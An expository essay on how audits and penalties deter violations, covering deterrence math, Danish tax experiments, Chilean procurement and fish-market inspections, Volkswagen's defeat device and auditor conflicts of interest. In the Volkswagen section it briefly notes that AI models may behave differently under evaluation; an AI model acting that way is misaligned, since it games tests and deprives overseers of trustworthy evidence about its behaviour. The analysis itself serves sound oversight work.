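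Nagin's explanation is that people can lose friends, standing and work after an arrest, whatever sentence follows. The deterrence condition gives the same result. A violator expects to lose a × d × r × (s × F + L), where L is the loss from publicity. A 10% increase in the detection rate, d, raises this expected loss by 10%. If s × F and L are both $30 million, a 10% increase in the fine, F, raises it by only 5%, because L does not depend on the fine.

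Larger corporate fines can still be useful. Nagin thinks that severity has diminishing returns, so the first months in prison deter much more than five years added to a twenty-year sentence. A company that risks only a trivial fine is at the low end of severity, where an increase can matter.

The speed of punishment may also matter. Tyler (2024) ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is less sure, because some people would rather get an unpleasant punishment over with, but he notes that postponing a fine always saves money. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, paying a $100 million fine after five years of appeals is equivalent to paying about $62 million today.

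### Fines at American paper mills

Studies of corporate offending give less consistent results. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined the available research on laws, inspections and sanctions and found no consistent deterrent effect of punitive sanctions on companies or individuals. In ten company-level studies, the average correlation between punishment and compliance was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by the same team, used 80 estimates from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single strategy that significantly reduced violations by companies, and it did not do so in every type of study. Combinations of several strategies reduced offending more consistently, by both companies and individuals.

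The underlying studies are a weak basis for ranking the strategies. Most were not experiments, and Simpson and colleagues found stronger deterrent effects in the less rigorous designs. Regulators also tend to punish the worst companies, which distorts comparisons just as targeted audits do. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has high confidence in the one by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whose approach to regulation resembles the recommended mixture, praised the later review as diligent but saw limits in the studies available for most of its tests (Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*). Simpson and colleagues note that fines are often smaller than the harm they punish. Mild punishments may therefore partly explain the absence of a clear effect.

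*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines the effect of fines on compliance at 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges into rivers and lakes every month, so the researchers could see violations even when no inspector had visited. In an average month, just over 2% of the mills exceeded their limits. Regulators punished few of these violations, and only 8 of the 23 authorities in the study imposed any fines for them.

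In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect than an additional fine, and formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

The deterrence condition explains why fines mattered so much here. The mills' own reports had already made detection likely, so further inspections could add little. But s was low, because mills had good reason to expect no penalty for a violation. A fine on one mill changed that belief throughout the state. Where detection is unlikely, as in the safety-testing example, the same fine would deter other firms much less.

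Regulators did not fine mills at random, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of a fine from other changes in the same state. Mills could also have responded to fines by falsifying their reports, but Shimshack and Ward found that reported compliance after a fine was no different when an inspector was present, which suggests that the reports were mostly honest. Employees also had a personal reason to report honestly, because they could be jailed for deliberately misreporting, while the company paid the fines for pollution.

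### Publicity as a penalty

Publicity can impose the loss L without a court, but only if people notice it. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, measured the effect of publicity on workplace safety in the United States. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, began to issue press releases about serious violators. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, OSHA issued a release when a penalty was at least $40,000 and sent it to local media and trade publications.

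The threshold for publicising penalties created something close to an experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty probably differs little from one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA publicised only the first. Johnson used this difference to study other workplaces and found that they complied substantially better and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance.

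A regulator that relied on publicity would still need inspectors, because each press release in the comparison followed an inspection that had found violations and led to a large proposed or imposed penalty. The release then made the finding known to many more employers.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared costly reactions from their own workers. Workers are an unusually effective audience for publicity because unsafe conditions threaten them personally and they can organise, demand higher pay or leave. The American Economic Association cautions in its summary of the study that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect. Publicity should deter less when a violation harms people who have no dealings with the company, since they cannot stop working for it or buying from it. It also deters little if readers cannot tell whether the finding is serious.

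### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can even increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals rose over the next few weeks to about twice their former level, and they stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. There was no similar rise at the four centres without a fine.

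Detection was easy and the penalty nearly certain, but 10 shekels was probably less than many parents would have paid for the extra time. The deterrence condition therefore predicts that the fine would not stop them, but it does not predict that late pickups would increase. To cause an increase, the fine must have weakened something that had been holding parents back.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, until the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, and then taken the small fixed fine as a sign that nothing worse would follow.

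Guilt is a less promising explanation for companies, but it is still relevant. Engineers and compliance staff may follow a safety rule because they think it is right, and their objections may carry less weight once management treats the fine as an ordinary expense. We cannot infer from the day-care experiment how often this happens. Uncertainty about the penalty is an explanation that applies more readily to companies. A firm that feared losing its licence may relax when it learns that the usual consequence is a modest payment.

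Fines on paper mills, by contrast, reduced violations. One reason may be that a mill could not infer a fixed price for violations from a neighbour's fine, because regulators had discretion over whether to punish and how severely, and a first fine could mean harsher penalties later. At the day-care centres, the fine for a tenth late arrival was the same as for the first. A regulator can avoid setting such a price by increasing the penalty for repeated violations and keeping the power to stop the activity altogether.

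### When a larger penalty does not help

Legislators often respond to violations by raising the maximum fine. This fails if courts or regulators become less willing to impose it. Suppose the fine in the safety-testing example doubles from $100 million to $200 million, but the chance that a report leads to a penalty falls from 30% to 12%. The expected fine after a report then drops from $30 million to $24 million. The sparing use of plant closures in Gujarat suggests that Becker's worry about reluctant juries applies to regulators too. A smaller penalty that regulators are willing to use can deter moderate violators better than a drastic one they are reluctant to impose.

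Raising a fine also adds no deterrence once the fine exceeds what the firm can pay. This limit matters most when a firm is close to bankruptcy, because it badly needs the money it could save by skimping on safety and has little left to lose. The regulator may also hesitate to impose a fine that would close the firm and put its employees out of work.

Finally, even a very large fine may be small compared with the gain from the violation. A fixed dollar maximum can deter a small company but be a minor expense for a large one. Tying the fine to the gain solves that problem, but violations must still be detected. Ignoring the effect of publicity, a fine of three times the gain deters only if the overall chance of paying it exceeds one-third, and in the original safety-testing example that chance was 3%.

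## Which violations leave evidence that an auditor can find

That 3% was low mainly because the auditor noticed skimped testing only one time in five. Other violations are much easier to detect. A restaurant inspector can see whether the licence is on the wall and measure the refrigerator's temperature herself. The temperature log is weaker evidence, because a cook can fill in a month of readings in five minutes. The inspector will probably never know whether the staff handled the chicken carefully last Tuesday.

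A violation is easier to detect if someone other than the violator holds a record of it. A supplier's invoice is better evidence than the buyer's own notes. Detection is also easier if the auditor can measure something again, as Olken's engineers did when they dug holes in the Indonesian roads. The rule must be precise enough to make a violation clear, as a filing deadline is.

An auditor can easily tell whether a company has made a required disclosure, and if a public register keeps a dated copy, a late filer cannot claim to have filed on time. The contents of a disclosure are harder to check. A company that must list its accidents can publish the list on time but leave out the worst one, and an auditor who reads only the list will not notice.

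Whether an auditor can find a violation of a procedure duty depends largely on who creates the record. If an outside laboratory carries out a required test and sends a bill, the auditor can check with the laboratory. But an auditor can't tell from a box ticked by the firm's own staff whether the test was done.

An auditor can check a result duty by taking her own measurement, provided the quantity doesn't change before she measures it. A road that is too thin will still be too thin next month, but the smoke from a chimney on the day of a visit may differ from the smoke of the night before. Instruments also have a margin of error, so a reading just above the limit may be a false finding.

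Even with every record and measurement, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a firm did enough to meet an adequacy duty. Gross failures are an exception, since no expert is needed to see that running no tests at all is inadequate. The closer the firm comes to a respectable effort, the more the verdict depends on which expert is judging.

### The Danish tax experiment

Tax returns are useful for studying the value of an independent record, because the same person can have some income with such a record and some without. For example, a hospital reports a nurse's wages to the tax office, but no third party reports what she earns from giving private piano lessons.

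In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds send most of their reports to the tax office by the end of January. In mid-March the office sends taxpayers a return with these figures already filled in, and they have until 1 May to change it. If a nurse lowers her wages on the return, the office can compare the new figure with the one her employer reported, but it has no such report to check if she leaves out income from giving piano lessons.

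Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax office on an experiment with 25,020 employees (a group that included pensioners and the unemployed) and 17,764 self-employed people. They randomly assigned half of them to an audit of the returns they filed in 2007. The tax office did not audit the other half, even if their returns would normally have aroused suspicion. The taxpayers did not know about the audits when they filed. Inspectors examined every line of the selected returns, which took up 21% of the office's audit resources that year.

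They found that taxpayers had failed to report about 1.8% of net income. Almost all of it was income that only the taxpayer had reported:

| Type of income | Evasion where a third party reported the income | Evasion where only the taxpayer reported it |
|---|---|---|
| All net income | 0.3% | 37% |
| Positive income only | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

Self-reported income made up only 5% of net income but 87% of the evasion that the inspectors detected.

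The 37% figure may exaggerate the contrast because it divides hidden income by self-reported net income, which is small because losses and deductions nearly cancel out the earnings. Leaving out these negative items gives 15.8%. However, both percentages cover only the evasion that inspectors could detect, and inspectors were more likely to miss income that nobody else had reported.

The lottery randomized who faced an audit, but not which income third parties reported. Self-employed contractors hid hardly any of the payments that their clients reported (last row of the table), so a greater willingness to cheat among people who choose self-employment is less plausible as the main explanation. Personal characteristics such as sex, marital status, church membership and home ownership explained about 2% of the variation in whether inspectors found an error. The presence and size of self-reported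 income, together with the tax office's own warning flags, explained 17%.

### What the audit letters added

In the spring of 2008, the tax office sent letters to two thirds of the employees from both halves of the experiment. It told one third that it would certainly audit their next return, and another third that it would audit half of the people in their group. The remaining third received no letter. The letters came after the pre-filled returns and about a month before the deadline, so the researchers could see which figures people then changed.

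Without a letter, 13.4% of taxpayers changed the net income on the pre-filled return. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all the extra changes increased taxable income. The letter announcing that an audit was certain had about twice the effect of the one announcing a 50% chance. This is evidence against Olken's guess that a 50% risk might achieve most of the deterrence of a guaranteed audit, although Danish taxpayers may differ from Indonesian road builders.

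The threat of a guaranteed audit changed few returns because most employees had little self-reported income to hide, and those who had some could still hope that the inspector would miss it. Fines were also rare, since inspectors found it hard to distinguish fraud from an honest mistake.

Taxpayers from the audited half also increased their reported net income in the following year by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more than the others did. That was 45% of the amount the inspectors had added to their returns in the first round. About nine-tenths of the increase was self-reported income. The letters then had little measurable effect on this group, probably because its members had already raised their estimate of the risk.

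Kleven and colleagues note in the published version of the study that neither the audits nor the letters affected income reported by third parties. Audits can deter more evasion where no such report exists, but that is also where auditors find evasion hardest to detect. The Danish results suggest that creating an independent record can improve compliance more than sending more auditors where there is no evidence to find.

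### The evasion that audits miss

American figures show a similar pattern. According to *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, taxpayers misreport 1% of income when a third party both reports it to the IRS and withholds tax from it. They misreport 6% of income with substantial reporting but no withholding, and 55% of income with little or no reporting, such as a sole proprietor's profits. This last kind of income accounts for $179 billion of the projected $696 billion in tax that Americans did not pay on time for 2022.

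These percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the 2022 projection assumes that people's reporting behaviour has not changed since. Bell (2026) reports in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that the IRS has postponed its next estimate, so no newer percentages are available.

The 55% does not show that Americans cheat more than Danes, because the Danish figures include only the evasion inspectors found, while the American ones add a statistical estimate of what they missed. This adjustment can be very large. Kleven and colleagues describe earlier American studies that took the evasion auditors had found without third-party reports and multiplied it by 3.28. If that factor was right, the auditors had found less than a third of such evasion. But the factor came from a 1976 survey of taxpayers, and people who hide income from the tax office may not be candid in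 a survey either.

Estimates of outright fraud are just as uncertain. *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, puts the annual loss between $116 billion and $304 billion.

Auditors may miss more violations where more money is at stake. The IRS (2022) acknowledges that its estimates cannot fully capture offshore activities or income from flow-through entities, which are businesses whose profits appear on their owners' tax returns. Guyton, Langetieg, Reck and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, compared the agency's random audits with data from its targeted enforcement and found that the random audits had missed most evasion through foreign accounts and flow-through entities. After correcting for this, they estimate that unreported income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the population to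 more than 20% in the top 1%. Sophisticated evasion that random audits do not detect accounts for 6 percentage points of the top 1%'s figure.

Their explanation is that good concealment has a fixed cost, because the taxpayer has to pay lawyers and set up a foreign company whether the account holds $50,000 or $50 million. This is worthwhile only for people who have a lot to hide and a realistic chance of being audited. The richest taxpayers meet both conditions, so the audit probability is relatively high in the same group where the detection rate is low. The exact size of the hidden income depends on assumptions about who owns it, but in any audit, finding few violations may mean that the group is honest or that it can afford to hide them.

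### What a sample of records can catch

Large organisations produce more records than anyone can read, so auditors take samples. If a share b of the records is bad and the auditor reads n of them at random, the chance that her sample contains at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − b)^n

Suppose a factory must inspect every machine once a day, and 2% of its inspection records are for inspections that never took place. A random sample of 60 records contains at least one false record about 70% of the time (1 − 0.98^60). The auditor must read 149 records to raise that to 95%. The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

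A single lapse is much easier to hide. If one record among 500 is forged, a random sample of 60 has only a 12% chance of including it (60 divided by 500), and the auditor would have to read 475 records to raise that chance to 95%. Yet one forged record can be worse than ten skipped routine checks if it concerns the only test that showed a dangerous fault.

The auditor must also recognise a bad record when she reads it. If she does so half the time, her chance of catching the factory that fakes 2% of its inspections falls from 70% to 45%, and her chance of catching the single forgery falls to 6%.

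Honest firms make mistakes too. Suppose that 0.5% of the records at a compliant factory are wrong because somebody entered the wrong date. A sample of 60 will contain at least one of these errors 26% of the time. If the auditor recognises every bad record and reports a violation whenever she finds one, her detection rate is 70% and her false-finding rate is 26%. Deterrence depends on the difference between the two rates, which is 44 percentage points. If she instead requires two bad records before reporting a violation, the false-finding rate drops to about 4%, which protects the honest factory. But her detection rate also drops, to 34%, and the difference shrinks to 30 points.

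Better information can help an auditor more than a larger sample. If an employee tells her that something went wrong in the second week of March, and there are 50 records from that week, she can read them all. Even a large sample from the inspection log cannot reveal a machine that nobody entered in it. To find that machine, she needs to check the log against a list from another source, such as the manufacturer's delivery notes.

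An auditor cannot determine from records alone, however many she samples, whether a genuine test was a good test. If a company tests the brakes of 500 cars on a dry road and records the results honestly, an auditor who reads all 500 reports can confirm that the company did every test, but not that the brakes will work in the rain. To judge that, she needs to know something about brakes, and she may have to run a different test herself.

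### Who uncovers fraud

Deliberate violators often make the records look right. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to steal from or cheat their employers. The culprits had created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. They had made no attempt to hide the fraud in only 11%.

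External auditors found 2% of these frauds, fewer than were found by accident (4%). Internal auditors, who work for the organisation all year, found 15%. Tips exposed 43%, the largest share, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

The 2% is not a detection rate, because we don't know how many of the frauds an external auditor had a chance to find, and the survey cannot include frauds that nobody discovered. It also doesn't count employees who stole nothing because they knew an auditor was coming. External auditors of company accounts look mainly for errors large enough to mislead investors, and the median fraud in the survey cost $104,000, a small sum for a large company. The frauds that external auditors did find had a median loss more than twice that of frauds discovered through tips.

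Size cannot be the whole explanation, because external auditors also uncover few of the big cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors revealed 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, revealed 7%. Employees revealed 17%, while the media and industry regulators each revealed 13%.

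Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by access to information. An accounts clerk whose boss asks her to backdate a contract learns of the fraud without looking for it, whereas an auditor sees only a contract with a plausible date. Incentives also matter, and some auditors may have noticed a fraud and kept quiet. But even an honest auditor would be more likely to find the fraud if she talked to the clerk. An audit that gives her time alone with employees and protects those who speak to her can detect a larger share of violations than one that gives her only their files.

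### Certificates at a factory and an implant maker

Clothing brands have long paid auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Anner (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, analysed 805 such audits from the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body made up of companies, universities and campaign groups. The audits emphasised wages, working hours and safety more than the right to form a union, bargain and strike.

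We would expect this if auditors report what they can see. An auditor can count fire exits in an afternoon, but a manager's threat to dismiss anyone who joins a union leaves no document, and workers may be afraid to mention it to a stranger whom that manager has just shown around. Anner prefers another explanation, that companies influence these programmes and have little interest in rights that would weaken their control over the workforce. The two explanations could both be true, and we can't separate them by counting findings, because violations that auditors could not detect and violations they did not look for are both missing from the data.

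A poor audit can miss even a locked fire exit. In August 2012, the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a labour standard that includes health and safety. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 people there. Many could not get out because exits were locked and windows had bars. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, which no safety audit could have been expected to foresee. RINA has denied wrongdoing.

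An auditor might miss a locked exit on a single visit, because a manager can unlock the door for the day of the inspection and lock it again afterwards. Window bars stay in place, however, and anyone who walked through the building could see them. The certificate is therefore better evidence of a poor inspection than of a hazard that was hard to detect.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) committed a violation that an auditor could have detected with a laboratory test. It filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system. According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits over about a decade, all announced in advance, and neither examined PIP's business records nor had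 the implants tested. The French health regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

PIP's founder admitted that staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. But they could not hide what was inside an implant that a hospital had already bought, and the supplier of the approved gel had its own sales records. A company that sells 1,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each needs at least 300 kilograms of gel. An auditor who finds invoices for only 100 kilograms from the approved supplier knows that the rest came from somewhere else.

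The court held that the European rules then in force did not generally oblige a certifier to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. It had to do more only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The detection rate therefore depended on the terms of the audit as much as on the violation. PIP had violated something close to a result duty. An outsider could have measured compliance with that duty, but PIP's auditor was checking whether the company had suitable procedures on paper.

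### What paperwork can still reveal

Paperwork violations can still be useful to auditors, because missing receipts are easy to find and a firm that cannot keep its receipts in order may be careless about other things too. In Indonesia, where most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure, the villages whose administration they rated more highly also had less money missing from their road projects. An auditor with ten factories to cover and time to examine only two thoroughly could reasonably start with the two with the worst-kept records.

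The auditor would be using the records to decide where to look, which requires much weaker evidence than proving a violation. A correlation between messy ledgers and theft across hundreds of villages can help with that, even though theft occurs in some villages with tidy ledgers and not in some with chaotic ones. But it cannot justify a fine for theft in any particular village. It is also a poor way to find careful fraudsters, who have good reason to keep their files in better order than anyone else.

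## How the audited adapt to what auditors check

Even an honest firm has a reason to put more work into what it knows an auditor will examine, and this may take effort away from things the auditor won't examine. The deterrence condition doesn't capture this effect because it applies to one violation at a time.

### Two tasks, one of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. A standardised exam can measure basic skills, but not curiosity or creative thinking. Paying for scores therefore gives teachers a reason to work harder on basic skills and neglect the rest.

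In a two-task version of the model, the worker spends t₁ hours on the measured task and t₂ on the other, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). She receives a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. She adds hours to a task until one more hour costs her as much as it brings in. If the tasks compete for her time and energy, an extra hour on the first makes an hour on the second more costly, so a higher α raises t₁ and lowers t₂. The employer cannot measure t₂, so he cannot pay for it and can encourage it only by lowering α.

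Audits create the same problem, with penalties in place of bonuses. Suppose a company's engineers run a standard safety test and search for unexpected faults. An auditor checks the test but can't check the search. Neither activity is much use without the other, so we can score the protection they provide by multiplying the hours spent on each. Suppose also that each increase in the penalty for skimping on the test leads the engineers to spend ten more hours a week on it and five fewer on the search.

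| Penalty | Hours on the standard test | Hours on the search | Total hours | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| Low | 30 | 15 | 45 | 450 |
| Medium | 40 | 10 | 50 | 400 |
| High | 50 | 5 | 55 | 250 |
| Very high | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

A low penalty makes the product safer, but a very high one leaves the public with no protection. Hours spent on the standard test rise with every increase in the penalty, so the auditor would see only improvement.

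In the extreme case, hours on the two tasks are perfect substitutes and the unmeasured task is essential. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort to it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder in a hurry would take less care over details. Rewards for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

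The result depends on the worker doing some unmeasured work willingly. Many teachers do, but if a company would never have searched for unexpected faults, a penalty can't make it search less. A penalty may even increase both the standard test and the search, if the equipment for the test makes the search cheaper. Another remedy in the model is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, although a company can still move money from one team to the other.

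### How audits discouraged auctions in Chile

Public bodies in Chile, such as hospitals, schools and ministries, can buy goods and services through an auction open to any qualified firm, or through a direct contract with a supplier they choose. The government had been urging officials to hold more auctions, which are more transparent and give losing bidders a reason to report irregularities. Officials who use a direct contract must cite one of 21 justifications, such as an emergency or the lack of another supplier.

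*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that audits had the opposite of the effect the government wanted. The checklist used by the national audit office, the Comptroller, had 53 checks for auctions and only 4 to 7, depending on the size of the purchase, for direct contracts. Other checks, such as whether the goods arrived on time, applied to both. To see what this meant in practice, the researchers persuaded the Comptroller to do additional audits of 105 contracts at 18 public bodies and record every check.

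| Average per contract | Direct contract | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | about 19 | almost 51 |
| Infractions found | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 12% | 24% |

The gap in checks hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the size and type of the purchase. Auditors found roughly nine infractions per hundred checks in both columns, so officials who held auctions do not seem to have been more careless. They had to complete more steps, and the auditors made more checks.

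Gerardino and colleagues measured officials' responses using a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. In 2011 and 2012, the Comptroller scored public bodies' importance based on factors such as budget and staff. It used cutoffs in this score to help decide which medium-risk bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were much like those just below it, but were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit. The bodies did not know the score existed, so they could not manipulate it. A sudden change in purchasing at the cutoff is therefore probably an effect of the audits.

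Just above the cutoff, the share of spending that went through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower than just below it, and the share that went through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher. Crossing the cutoff led to an audit for fewer than one body in five, so the effect on the bodies audited for that reason must have been several times larger. Dividing the drop in the auction share by the fraction of bodies affected gives a fall of 38 to 49 points, but the researchers consider this figure too imprecise to rely on. The shift grew during the year of the audit and was about half as large the year after.

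Officials justified more than half of the additional direct contracts as emergencies. That justification is easy to abuse, because an official can make almost any purchase urgent by waiting long enough. Firms became less likely to win contracts from public bodies they had not sold to before. Prices seem to have risen by 10% to 15%, but comparable prices were available for only a small group of products.

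Officials probably feared consequences other than formal punishment. In 2021, Gerardino and colleagues surveyed procurement officers whose employers had recently undergone an audit. Fewer than 20% thought that dismissal, demotion or a criminal penalty was very likely after a finding, but 66% thought a reprimand from a supervisor was. 73% rated the consequences as a whole at least as severe as losing 5% of their income in the following year. These percentages are rough, because only 213 officers replied, 27% of those contacted, about a decade after the audits in the main analysis. They do suggest that a finding can hurt the person responsible even if no authority imposes a penalty. In that sense the audits were an effective deterrent, but they deterred officials from using auctions.

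The researchers also considered whether audits left officials too busy to organise auctions. This is unlikely, because the officials reported spending a median of only five hours on an audit. Bodies that had just been audited were also no less likely to be audited again the next year.

### Offsetting a correction elsewhere

A firm can also correct the figure that the auditor checks and change another to cancel the correction. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax office emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to amend their tax returns because they had reported less revenue than their customers, credit card records or other sources indicated. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that only 11% to 19% of the firms did so, depending on the tax year. An emailed notice was a weak threat, because the tax office could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if an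 official had delivered it in person.

When the notice stated the revenue figure from outside sources, firms that raised their reported revenue added an average of 93 cents for every dollar missing, but they also reported 96 cents in extra costs for every dollar of revenue they added. At these rates, a firm with $100,000 of missing revenue would add $93,000 in revenue and about $89,000 in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by less than $4,000. Firms most often put the extra costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which the tax office could hardly verify without a full audit.

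Some of these costs may have been real. Firms that hide sales sometimes hide costs as well, because a small firm with a normal profit rate attracts less attention than a large one with a tiny profit. But honest mistakes are a poor explanation for why the added costs matched the added revenue so closely, or why 28% of notified firms had originally reported no revenue. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the costs were probably fake.

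In Denmark, reports from employers and banks almost eliminated evasion on the income they covered. Ecuador's experience shows that such reports are less effective when a tax depends on both revenue and costs and outsiders report only part of each. Indonesian officials may have adapted in a similar way when they gave road jobs to relatives, since the auditors did not check who had been hired.

### Learning the inspector's timetable

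Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studies enforcement of the 2015 ban, when the fisheries authority sent inspectors to street markets chosen by lottery. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and had to pay a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers measured sales independently by sending trained shoppers who posed as customers and tried to buy hake.

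In markets assigned to inspections, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points compared with markets with no intervention. But the shoppers found that some vendors kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors were less likely to fine them. When the researchers also counted hidden and "frozen" hake, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant.

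In their model, a vendor who hides her hake expects to gain

v − c − θ × (1 − g) × Ω

where v is the profit from selling it, c the cost of hiding it, θ the chance of a visit, g the chance that hiding it works, and Ω the fine. Suppose she makes $40 a day from hake and faces a 30% chance of a visit. Selling openly would cost her $60 in expected fines, so she stops. After several visits she notices that inspectors rarely open the cooler. If hiding the fish costs $5 and works 60% of the time, her expected fine falls to $24, and she gains $11 a day by selling hake again. In terms of the deterrence condition, the detection rate, d, falls as she learns from each visit.

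Vendors could also learn the inspectors' timetable. The same vendors move between markets during the week, so if inspectors always come on Tuesday morning, the vendors can sell hake on Friday. The researchers randomly varied whether the visits were predictable. Unpredictable visits reduced sales of hake in any form by 19 points, compared with 6 points for predictable visits. The 6-point reduction was statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and the difference between the two schedules was significant (p = 0.036).

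Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also argue that frequent visits can backfire by teaching vendors the loopholes faster. Sales fell by 7 points in markets with frequent visits and by 16 points in those with fewer. This is consistent with their argument, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

### Behaving well only during the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of the official laboratory test, in which a car on rollers follows a fixed sequence of speeds. The company therefore did not need to know when a test would take place. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. American regulators made the violation public in 2015, after researchers had used portable instruments to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

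The legal limit on emissions was a result duty. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't represent what the cars emitted on the road. The cars would have passed the same test however many times it was repeated. Auditors face a similar difficulty with AI models that behave differently under evaluation.

### Surprise, variation and equal scrutiny

The experiment in Chilean fish markets supports the use of unannounced visits. They cost more than visits on a fixed schedule because inspectors must be available on more days. They work best against violators who need warning to prepare, such as a factory manager who unlocks the fire exits on the morning of an inspection. They are less useful against a vendor who keeps her hake in the cooler all month, and they don't help with software that can detect when it is being tested.

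The auditor has to vary what she examines to deter those violators. Suppose there are 50 possible checks and she has time for 10. If she always makes the same 10, a firm can ignore the other 40. If she draws 10 at random on each visit, each check has a 20% chance of being selected, and the firm has a reason to comply with all of them. But the penalty for skipping a step that costs $10,000 must then exceed $50,000 to deter the firm, even if the auditor never misses a violation she checks for and every finding leads to a penalty.

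The evidence for varied checks is weaker. Road tests exposed Volkswagen, but that is one case. The fish experiment varied the days inspectors visited but not where they searched, so it did not test whether opening more coolers would have helped.

Keeping the auditor's information secret does not necessarily make firms more honest either. In Ecuador, the notices for one tax year did not say how much revenue was missing, and firms that made a correction added only 36 cents for every missing dollar. They apparently underestimated what the tax office knew. Stating the figure brought in more revenue, but it also let firms see when they could stop correcting. The tax office did not randomly choose which firms learned the figure, so other differences between the years may explain part of the gap.

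For Chile's procurement audits, Gerardino and colleagues suggest making the expected cost of an audit similar for auctions and direct contracts. The Comptroller could check only a sample of the steps in each auction, audit direct contracts more often, or punish their overuse more heavily. The study did not test any of these changes. Auditors who checked fewer steps would also miss some genuine violations in auctions. Another proposal is to examine more thoroughly whether each direct contract was justified. This would target the decision the government wanted to influence, but auditors would then have to judge, perhaps two years later, whether an emergency had been real.

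## Whether auditors report what they find

An auditor who notices a violation still has to decide whether to report it. In the safety-testing example, the probability that she would, r, was only 50%. If she had reported everything she found, the firm's expected penalty would have doubled and skimping would no longer have been profitable. Doubling her detection rate had the same effect, but full reporting requires no new knowledge about testing.

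One reason to keep quiet is money. A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can also decline to hire her again. A bad report can cost her this client, and a reputation for severity can cost her others. A calculating auditor leaves out a finding if

V > q × P

where V is the profit she would lose by reporting it, q the chance that someone exposes the omission, and P what exposure would cost her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would lose $300,000 in future business and that her licence is worth $2 million. She then reports honestly only if q is above 15%.

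The conflict of interest also lowers the detection rate, because an auditor who would rather not find a problem can search less thoroughly. Reputation sometimes counteracts this, because a firm that wants to convince a bank gains little from an auditor who approves everybody. But if the firm needs the report only to satisfy a regulation, a cheap and lenient auditor will do.

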